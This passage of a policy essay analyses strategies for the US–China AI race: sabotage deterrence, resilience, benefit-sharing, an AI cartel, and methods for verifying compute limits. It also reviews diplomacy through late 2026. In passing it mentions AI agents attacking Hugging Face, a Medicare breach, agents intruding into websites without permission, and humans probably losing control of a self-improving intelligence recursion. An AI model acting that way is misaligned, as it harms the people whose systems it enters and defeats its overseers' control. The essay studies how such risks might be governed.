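Hendrycks and colleagues think it is impractical for states to protect their data centres from sabotage. Above-ground data centres can't currently be defended against hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. The researchers still want formal understandings that no state will try to fortify its data centres, because even a rumour of fortification could cause alarm. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972,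 in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

They don't expect the standoff to last for decades. While it lasts, the fear of sabotage would give states a reason to open their projects to inspection, so that rivals could see there was nothing to attack.

### Would the threat of sabotage deter anyone?

Deterrence requires a state to notice when its rival breaks the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying would usually be enough, since a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would expose the internal messages of most AI companies. They would also add inspections, and suggest that an AI system might one day examine a project's code on site and report only whether the project was following the rules.

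Large projects are hard to hide, but it is harder to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial work that uses the same buildings and chips. As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that a rival makes a real bid, and that an intelligence service would detect 90 percent of real bids but raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the years without one. Only about 27 percent of its alarms would then be genuine. Even a good service could therefore raise mostly false alarms if real bids were rare.

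*Superintelligence Strategy* also gives no test for when a project becomes "destabilizing", and it lists defining escalation thresholds among the problems that have no neat technical solution. The most natural candidate for a threshold is what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which many copies of an AI system design the next generation without people. According to the paper, people would probably lose control of a recursion that ran at full speed. But AI companies already use agents in their research, so someone would have to decide how much automation counts as destabilizing.

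In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. If so, no single step would justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want each power to make known in advance the escalating responses it might use, so that rivals do not mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war. Rivals would still not know what would trigger those responses.

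The number of targets makes sabotage by a large physical attack less likely to work, but Hendrycks and colleagues think such an attack is probably unnecessary because cyberattacks can do enough damage. They add that training runs are so unpredictable that a developer might mistake sabotage for bad luck.

Secrecy makes sabotage safer for the attacker, but it weakens deterrence. A government that blames its own engineers for a sabotaged training run has no reason to fear trying again. Sabotage may also cause only a delay. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced them. A short delay might be enough if the attacker used it to negotiate. But Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could block the attack, which gives both sides a reason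 to hurry.

The last condition is that attacks stay limited. Hendrycks and colleagues propose building large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and developing better cyberweapons, so that states need not use missiles. In his chapter in the RAND collection, Karl Mueller explains why a defender might instead place targets near civilians. A strike there looks more likely to cause escalation, which may discourage an attacker. Moving data centres away from cities would therefore reduce the deaths from an attack but might make one more likely.

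Mazarr's most fundamental objection is to comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War, each side could retaliate even after a surprise attack, so neither gained by striking first. MAIM instead depends on states being constantly ready to strike before a rival finishes its project. Mazarr and his colleagues think this could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

The best reply is that the great powers would sabotage each other anyway, so agreeing on rules is safer. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also presents MAIM largely as a forecast of what countries will do. If the forecast is right, known steps of escalation and remote data centres would reduce an existing danger, but if it is wrong, a government that adopted MAIM would create a new threat. Mazarr finds little sign so far that the American or Chinese government thinks this way. American officials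 assume they can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the contest as gradual.

### The Rideout strategy

The strategy's name recalls nuclear forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller propose making the US AI industry more resilient and building defences against rivals' new weapons, so that the United States has options however the AI race turns out.

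Protection, as Mueller's chapter describes it, could include defences against missiles and hackers, decoys, hardened buildings, spare capacity at home or in allied countries, and plans for rebuilding. These would make an attack on the leader less likely to succeed. Defences against new weapons would matter more if the United States fell behind, because a country that can counter a rival's new weapons has less reason to destroy the laboratory that designs them.

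The Rideout strategy does well on MAIM's threshold condition, since nobody has to decide when to attack. It still needs good intelligence, because a country must know which weapons to prepare for. However, mistakes would be less dangerous, because a government that misread its rival's progress would waste money on the wrong defence rather than start a war.

Protection is less certain to work, because a defender has to cover many points and an attacker can choose the weakest. Cheap attacks are especially hard to discourage. An operation that cost $10 million and had a 2 percent chance of doing $1 billion worth of damage would be worthwhile for an attacker that wanted the damage. Protection would therefore work better against missiles than against hacking. Private companies would have to pay for much of it, and they may refuse to fund spare data centres while they compete with each other.

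The case for riding out a rival's lead is also much stronger if AI improves gradually over many years, because armed forces could adapt to each new weapon. If a rival's lead became decisive within months, a defence that took five years to build would arrive too late, and a country would have to rely on its nuclear weapons.

A rival might also find these preparations threatening. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to renounce the fortified data centres that the Rideout strategy might favour. Mueller replies that most protective measures pose little threat because, like backup generators, they can't be used to attack. This is convincing for spare parts and better cybersecurity, but less so for a huge underground data centre, which could look like preparation for a breakout.

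Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, tries to reduce such fears by adding formal pledges by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. Both would keep investing in AI so that neither fell far behind, gather as much intelligence as possible about the other's progress, and prepare their societies for attacks and accidents involving AI. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for the pledges to do much by themselves. His proposal works best if both countries stay roughly level in AI, which neither government can guarantee.

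### Sharing the benefits or the power

Assurance strategies would make losing the AI race less frightening. The leading country could promise its rival income, medicines or access to its best models. It could also share power, for instance by giving other countries votes on how a very advanced system may be used. A rival that feared coercion might care little about income, because money would not stop the leading country from dictating terms to it.

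A promise might be easier to get before the winner is known, since each side would be insuring itself against defeat. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would commit in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. It would spread wealth, but it would not bind governments or limit what they did with AI.

It is difficult for a country to make promises that it would still keep once it became much stronger. Ronald Reagan faced this problem at Reykjavik in 1986, when he offered to share American missile defences with the Soviet Union once they worked. Mikhail Gorbachev did not take the offer seriously, pointing out that the United States would not even share oil-drilling or dairy equipment. China would similarly doubt an American promise to share AGI today, because the United States restricts Chinese companies'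 access even to rented chips.

The Baruch Plan of 1946 is an older precedent for power-sharing. The United States offered to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority and give up its bombs, but only after a system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each side feared having to keep its part of the bargain before the other did.

Mueller thinks rewards work best when they are continuous, depend on good behaviour and leave little to gain from breaking the deal. For example, the country leading in AI could supply chips or model access every month while its rival refrained from sabotage. This might restrain the weaker country, but not the leader once it no longer needed the deal. The weaker country would be safer if it received something the leader couldn't take back, such as data centres on its own soil, or if both countries could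 switch off the most dangerous projects. Hendrycks and colleagues mention such joint off-switches, though a leader might secretly build a project without one.

Each safeguard has a drawback for the state leading in AI. Sharing technology may make a rival less suspicious, but Mueller points out that it also makes the rival better able to attack. A shared off-switch would let one government stop the other's research for selfish reasons. Leaders might also disagree about what counts as a fair share.

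Assurance is easier to check than MAIM in one respect, because a country knows whether promised chips have arrived. But it can't easily know whether the leading country has kept a better model for itself. Full power-sharing therefore seems unlikely to remove the fear of falling behind while the United States and China distrust each other as much as they do now. Smaller steps could still help. Mueller suggests that even a joint project without China might reassure Beijing, if Chinese leaders thought America's allies would restrain the project.

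He also advises whichever country leads to stop exaggerating the military power that AGI would bring. In an exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants' views about the advantage of getting AGI first affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but endanger stability with China. But governments have limited control over such beliefs because companies attract investors by promising dramatic results.

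The three strategies can't be fully combined, because a country can't leave its data centres exposed to reassure a rival and also make them hard to attack. Mueller finds some measures that conflict with few others, such as better tracing of hidden attacks, which would help a victim retaliate against the right country and make secret sabotage less tempting.

### Why classic arms control fits AI poorly

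Arms control is a more familiar proposal, in which rivals agree to limits and inspect each other. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the great powers would voluntarily halt development at a dangerous capability such as hacking, because armed forces want such capabilities. They also think each side would suspect the other of continuing development in secret.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give a more general reason in the RAND collection. They compared the major weapon technologies of the past 150 years and found that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian versions look alike, which makes cheating easy, and the technology is also used across much of the economy and the armed forces, so that inspections expose many other secrets. They call this combination the "dead zone".

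Nuclear technology mostly avoids the dead zone because its uses are narrow. An inspector in a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. But an inspector who examined an advanced AI model closely enough to judge its military uses might see its algorithms and training data, and learn how the armed forces planned to use it. That knowledge could help a rival in a war or a competitor in business. Vaynman and Volpe therefore consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency fundamentally flawed for general-purpose models.

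Their argument is strongest against treaties that must distinguish between military and civilian uses. A cap on training compute applies to both, so inspectors would not have to determine what a model was for. They would still have to find out what the chips were doing, and a military might not let them in.

### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe propose changing AI's military uses so that outsiders can recognise them. They see rockets as an encouraging precedent. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had put missiles in hardened underground silos and kept space launchers above ground. Each choice had its own practical reasons, but together they made missiles and space launchers easier to tell apart.

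An "AI cartel" would deliberately make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. The leading AI states and companies would agree that military systems must carry a digital mark, run on special hardware or separate networks, and explain their decisions in a way people can follow. Members would audit each other's military systems. They would supply military AI only to countries that adopted the same rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group attaches conditions to nuclear exports. States could still build AI weapons, but they would give up the option of disguising them as civilian products.

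Companies might join for commercial reasons, since armed forces are rich customers and a government can choose to buy only from members. Vaynman and Volpe cite the American chemical industry, which faced possible losses of $600 million a year if the United States stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments could also make membership cheaper by providing tools for detecting violations, as customs agencies do in the scheme that keeps diamonds from war zones off the market.

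A mark can show that a system is military, but a state that wanted to cheat would leave it off, so an unmarked system isn't necessarily civilian. Separation would also be expensive, since the Pentagon buys models from companies that sell similar ones to the public. If armed forces had to use different hardware and training data, their systems might fall behind commercial ones, and a government that felt disadvantaged would be tempted to leave the agreement.

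According to Vaynman and Volpe, a cartel can work only if a country that cheats cannot gain a large military advantage or keep one secret for long, the first country to reach AGI cannot eliminate its adversaries, and the rules do not expose important company secrets. If the first two conditions hold, leaders also have much less reason to attack preventively. A cartel could therefore help prevent arms races and keep countries from misreading each other's deployments, but it would be least reliable in the situation that MAIM addresses, where one country seems about to gain a decisive lead.

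## Could states check that a rival was keeping an AI agreement?

Before accepting a cap on AI training or a limit on military AI, a government would want to know whether its rival could cheat unnoticed. Today it would have to rely mainly on spies, satellites and whistle-blowers. Within several years, monitoring equipment in data centres might let it check large training runs, but better algorithms, small runs and the uses of a finished model would still be hard to detect.

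### What outsiders can see

The naval treaties of the 1920s needed no inspectors because battleships were too big to hide. Large-scale AI is also fairly conspicuous, because it takes thousands of specialised chips, which need buildings, cooling and electricity. An Nvidia H100 chip uses roughly as much power as an American home, so a data centre with 100,000 of them uses as much as a small city. Many people also know about the work. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models.

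An algorithm fits in a small file or a researcher's memory. A finished model is easy to copy, and many models run on ordinary computers. Even at a known data centre, the building and power lines don't show what the chips are computing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that the chips did the work their owner declared, that this work followed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large jobs, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheat has to get past only one of these checks, and a clever one would choose the weakest. If three checks would each catch a violation 90 percent of the time and the fourth only 30 percent, that cheat would face a 30 percent risk of being caught. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, because checking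 smaller ones would take more precise methods and intrude on many more people.

### The methods

The table draws mainly on Baker and colleagues' study, a RAND working paper based on published research and 18 interviews with experts.

| Method | What it can show | How ready it is | Secrets it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and supply-chain tracking | Who owns the chips and where they are | Feasible for new chips; harder for existing ones | Locations of data centres |
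| On-site inspections | Whether declared equipment is present and intact | Familiar from nuclear sites; weak against hidden sites | Layout and security of a site |
| Security features in chips | Which code, data and model the chips used | Partly available; not secure enough | Models and data, if someone hacks the feature |
| Devices on network connections | Whether data traffic fits the declared work | Research stage | Models and data, unless the devices are sealed |
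| Power and other physical sensors | Whether chips did more work than declared | Research stage | How busy a data centre is |
| Satellite images | Large buildings, cooling and power supplies | In use | Little that rivals can't already see |
| Interviews and whistle-blowers | Violations that staff know about | Could start quickly | Anything staff reveal beyond the agreed questions |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | In use | Anything spies can reach |

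A chip register would give each advanced chip an identity number and record every change of owner or location. Belfield proposes starting with such a register, then tracking chips from the factory and auditing them at random. Random audits can be effective even when they check few chips. If 1 percent of a country's million declared chips were missing, an inspector who looked for 300 chosen at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding that at least one was missing.

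But an audit can't find chips that were never registered, and tracking is still poor. In November 2026, Trump ordered a crackdown on companies suspected of illegally passing Nvidia's advanced chips to China, the third such order that year, according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* A register that both countries trusted would also have to cover chips made in China.

Cloud providers could report how much computing each customer does. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes this for American export controls. A provider would multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed used and the time they ran. It would report the totals twice a year. This might reveal a month-long training run, but usually too late to stop it.

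Inspectors could learn more from devices inside data centres. Some chips already have secure boot, which lets them run only approved system software. That software could sign a record of every job, giving inspectors the clearest view of what the chips did. But researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's related security technologies in 2024 alone. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion, based on figures from Baker and colleagues. Each government might also have to trust chips that its rival had designed.

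Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these problems. Owners could attach them to existing chips, and both governments could inspect their simpler designs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a focused effort might design, build and install such devices in as little as several months, while new security features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. The most precise system might need millions of devices, one for every chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler arrangement that records traffic only where a data centre connects to the outside world. The recordings would be raw evidence of what the chips had done, and someone would still have to check them against the rules.

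Physical sensors leave a margin of error. If they could account for 99 percent of the work in a data centre with 100,000 chips, the remaining 1 percent would equal the work of 1,000 chips.

Methods that rely on people are the quickest to set up. If each of GPT-4's 287 listed contributors independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent. With only 20 people, it would be 18 percent. A government that meant to cheat would choose a small, loyal team, and Baker and colleagues warn that AI could reduce the number of people needed. AI companies' growing use of agents in research therefore weakens one of the few methods that are nearly ready.

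Satellite images and searches for hidden sites are only supplements in Baker and colleagues' plan, because a determined state could get around them. Doing so would take more money and people, though, which would make a leak more likely. Intelligence agencies can work without the rival's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. But a government may be unable to share its evidence without exposing its source.

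### What governments could check, and when

Harack and colleagues assess whether states could verify several kinds of agreement today, and whether they could after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
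| Detect and respond to emergencies in AI computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Most of the treaties proposed against loss of control belong in the fourth row, so their supporters are relying on equipment that does not yet exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists four technologies that these proposals need and that are not yet good enough: meters on chips, cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules, hardware that enforces limits, and checks that protect privacy. Harack and colleagues' "yes" is therefore a forecast, and they say it depends on political will. American and Chinese researchers have begun to study the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation to explore what the two countries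 could check and where the limits lie.

### Why a compute cap wears out

Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100's peak speed is about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice it might sustain 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. At that rate it would do about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so a run at the cap would take about 29,000 chip-days, or about 29 days for a developer with 1,000 chips.

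If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after three years the same capability would take one twenty-seventh of the compute. The 1,000 chips could reach it in about one day, or 37 chips in 29 days. Faster chips would further reduce the time or the number of chips needed.

The rate of progress is uncertain. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition had fallen by a factor of about 1.7 a year since 2012. The threefold estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues is for language models, and its margin of error ranges from about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about fourfold. The table shows how long 1,000 chips would need at each of the three central rates.

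| Yearly gain in efficiency | Now | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 29 days | 17 days | 6 days | 2 days |
| 3-fold | 29 days | 10 days | 1 day | 3 hours |
| 4-fold | 29 days | 7 days | 11 hours | 41 minutes |

A low cap might last longer than the threefold figure suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, attributes most of the measured gains to the switch to transformers, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute, and finds much slower progress for small models. But nobody knows whether future inventions will follow the same pattern.

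Negotiators could lower the cap as algorithms improved, but the cap would soon cover projects too small for Baker and colleagues' methods. MIRI's draft agreement therefore also restricts research. If restrictions slowed algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, then after three years the 1,000 chips would still need about nine days.

Research is harder to monitor than training because people can develop new ideas without a data centre. Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting large experiments, which developers use to find out whether an idea works at scale. Baker and colleagues mention limits on such experiments and on chip-making as costly ways to gain time. They doubt that any system could hold back a given capability forever, so they would use verification to watch the most advanced models while societies prepared defences. That plan fails if, as MIRI expects,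 there is no adequate defence against superintelligence.

Building the system also takes time, and Harack and colleagues allow five years. If the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third of its previous level each year, it would fall by a factor of 243 over that period. Their scheme includes small data centres to account for rapid progress and for training spread across many sites. This makes the scheme more robust but gives inspectors many more places to check.

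### Catching cheats without exposing secrets

A government will accept inspections only if they reveal enough to catch its rival cheating but not so much that they weaken its own position. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that any level of access could do both for general-purpose AI.

When governments put secrecy first, a treaty can become easier to break, as happened with biological weapons. The 1972 convention that banned them has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors might have learned biotechnology companies' trade secrets. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years afterwards.

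Vaynman and Volpe's AI cartel would make violations easier to recognise, while Harack and colleagues try to make each inspection reveal less. In their scheme, equipment in a company's data centre would produce a short code for each piece of data, software and model that the chips used. The code would reveal nothing about the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed them. The company would later encrypt the originals and send them to a neutral data centre that both governments had built and guarded. Computers there would check that the files matched the codes, then test whether the work had followed the rules. Each government would learn the result without seeing the other's files.

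Inspectors could also rerun random parts of the training to see whether they got the declared result. They might want to keep their tests secret so that a developer could not prepare a model to pass them, but the developer would worry that a secret test could be used to steal its model. Baker and colleagues suggest letting only a tiny amount of information leave the building, perhaps just "pass" or "fail".

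This would answer much of Vaynman and Volpe's objection, because no inspector would need to see the algorithms. The UK AI Security Institute has tried something similar in a small pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But Anthropic and a British agency have little reason to sabotage each other, whereas the American and Chinese governments would each have to assume that the other's best hackers were trying to break in. Both would also have to trust the equipment, and nobody can fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues therefore propose using older and simpler chips in the monitoring devices, which the two countries could make together.

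Even a perfect test would expose some secrets, because inspectors need to know where the chips are, and an army may not want a rival to know that. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. For especially sensitive users, Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centres in movable containers, which inspectors could examine and fit with monitors before the owner moved them to an undisclosed location.

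### Why military AI is harder to check

Rules about how armed forces use AI would be much harder to check than a cap on training compute, because the same model can both summarise supply records and choose targets. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves the detection of forbidden uses, such as AI in nuclear systems, to future research.

Limits on AI weapons are the hardest to check. An inspector could confirm that a drone can't fire without a person's approval, and a software update the next day could remove that requirement without changing how the drone looks. A monitoring device inside the drone might detect the change, but few commanders would accept a device that could reveal the drone's position or let an enemy interfere with it. Small models can also run on the drone itself, so there may be no data centre to monitor.

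Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that people should stay in charge of military AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

### A success and a failure

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is one of the best examples of successful verification. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They exchanged lists of missiles and sites, and inspectors from each country checked the other's lists and watched it destroy its missiles. By 1991 they had eliminated 2,692 missiles.

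Inspectors also kept a permanent watch at one missile factory in each country. The Soviet factory still made a legal missile that looked much like a banned one, so the Americans X-rayed part of the missiles as they left. They could identify the type this way without seeing the whole design. George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, admitted that verification could never be perfect, but he thought several overlapping methods would be good enough.

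The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Russia denied the accusation. The inspections had worked, but they could not cover a new missile that appeared after they ended.

Nuclear inspections failed in Iraq. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared and found none missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at the same complex the earlier inspectors had visited. Those earlier inspectors had done the job set by their rules, which was to check what Iraq had declared.

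Wider inspection powers then created the opposite problem, a false suspicion of cheating. Iraq gave up its banned weapons during the 1990s but kept obstructing inspectors, partly because Saddam Hussein feared they would expose the organisations that protected him. Other governments took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no stockpiles.

Inspectors can count AI chips and watch the factories that make them, as they could with the INF missiles, but they can't do the same for algorithms or finished models. A country that had stopped training large models might also be unable to prove that it had no secret data centre, just as Iraq could not prove that it had no banned weapons. A chip register would help, because the more chips a country could account for, the less computing power it could be hiding. But accounting for 99 percent of a million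 chips would still leave 10,000 missing, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days.

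## What have governments agreed so far?

No international agreement requires the United States or China to limit how it trains AI, so inspectors would have little to verify even if the monitoring equipment existed. Governments have mostly issued political statements and started talks. The few binding rules come from Europe and do not cover the armed forces.

| Agreement | Kind | Risk it addresses | What it obliges governments to do |
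|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Binding law in 27 countries | Loss of control | Make developers of the largest models assess and reduce serious risks |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Treaty, binding on countries that ratify it | Neither directly | Protect human rights and democracy from harm by AI |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons (2024) | Political statement | War | Keep the decision to use nuclear weapons with people, though nobody can enforce this |
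| US–China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Talks | Both | Meet again and set up the channel |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI (November 2026) | Spoken, by the American account | War | Unclear |
| Autonomous-weapons mandate (November 2026) | Talks under an existing treaty | Mainly harm to civilians, partly war | Draft an instrument within two years |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | Research and talks | Loss of control, among other civilian risks | Nothing |
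| AI summits (2023–2026) | Political statements | Loss of control at first, later mostly access to AI | Nothing |
| Network of AI institutes (2024) | Technical cooperation | Loss of control | Nothing |
| Military-AI declarations (2023–2026) | Political statements | War | Nothing enforceable |

### Binding law

The EU AI Act comes closest to a binding rule against loss of control. Since August 2025 it has required companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU to test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in this group, even if its developer is American or Chinese. A code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists loss of control as one of four risks they must assess. But the Act excludes military uses. It also excludes research and testing on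 a model before it reaches the market, so it may not have applied to the prototype that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that ratify it must assess and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty does not cover national defence, and countries that join need not apply it to national security. The Biden administration signed it, but a signature without ratification creates few duties. The treaty might help a little against gradual disempowerment, because it protects people's part in public decisions. It has no rules specifically about AI that escapes control.

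Armed forces must also obey the ordinary laws of war when they use AI. Those laws protect civilians and prisoners once fighting has begun, but they do little to stop an AI error from starting the fighting.

### The United States and China before Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That month, an American official publicly urged China and Russia to promise that only people would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as the United States, Britain and France already had. Biden and Xi made that promise together in Lima on 16 November 2024, and both governments published it. The one-sentence promise includes no means of verification and does not cover AI in warning systems or war planning. It was still progress, because China had not said this before.

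The Trump administration took up the subject again within its trade talks with China. The two countries held their first AI dialogue under that arrangement in September 2026, during the eighth round of trade consultations, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's UDN. Trade negotiators meet often, which may help keep the dialogue going, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt it. Neither man is in charge of armed forces or AI testing.

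Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments published the results on 25 and 26 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence" (SI). China's own text uses "AI" throughout. The table compares the September texts, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and what each side said after the Shenzhen meeting in November.

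| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next session | "By" November 2026 | "In" November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control, after Shenzhen | People must take part in major military decisions | AI must always remain under human control; armed forces not mentioned |

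The September texts match closely. Their different terms would matter only if someone later took "SI incidents" to mean incidents involving superintelligence, which does not exist. Nothing in the American text suggests that reading.

Xi put more weight on people abusing AI than on AI escaping control. According to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that their countries could work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. The incident channel could help address both risks.

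The US and Chinese governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This work has progressed further than the AI channel because the armed forces already met regularly. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and officers discussed safety at sea and in the air in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports. The officers in Shanghai reviewed the two countries' rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, which date from 2014 and 2015, before either side had many autonomous vessels. Extending the rules to autonomous ships and aircraft might do more to prevent a flash war than another general statement about AI.

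### An incident channel without published rules

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, and to set up the direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel was working yet. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

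UDN reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next session. It is unclear whether that session took place. Three days before it was due, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that it cover what developers must do before they release a system. This would fit Bessent's plan to compare testing methods and move the dialogue from reporting accidents towards preventing them.

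The most important missing detail is the threshold for an alert. Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gets into websites or other online resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

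In 2026, Triolo's test might have required Washington to tell Beijing about the attack on Hugging Face, an American company, but Chan's probably would not have, because the agents did little damage. The Medicare breach would probably have fallen outside both tests, because the portal was in a third country and the harm was small. A low threshold would produce many alerts, each revealing something about the sender's most advanced systems to a rival, while a high one might leave the line unused until a disaster, when nobody would have practised answering it.

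Governments also can't warn each other about incidents they don't know about. Triolo says both countries would first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. If a company waited as long as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach, the other government would learn of the incident late, even with a well-staffed hotline.

Melanie Sisson separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel addresses loss of control in the first case and war in the second. Technical staff could probably handle most calls about accidents, but she thinks word of any incident that affected nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. A government might not know at first whether it was facing an accident or an attack, so assigning them to entirely separate offices would be risky.

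Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still sees value in the talks, which could help each government understand the risks.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The talks lasted about an hour and also covered Iran, farm exports and trade, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Three days earlier, the United States had introduced a rule restricting China's access to rented chips.

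The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He described the agreement in two ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said people should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", which would cover a missile-defence system that fires by itself at an incoming missile. He also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which might allow thousands of automatic strikes once a person had approved the operation.

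VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the point appears in no written statement from the talks. China's published account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for both countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems, and that Washington has not said whether a commander would have to confirm each attack.

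Bessent was on the trip and had no obvious reason to invent the agreement, and China's wording is compatible with his. But he was presenting it as an achievement of the president he serves, and one official's summary on television is a weak basis for a rule about war. The Lima promise covers only the use of nuclear weapons, but it is better established because both governments wrote it down. A shared text on Shenzhen would settle much of the doubt. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. They expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

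### The conference on autonomous weapons

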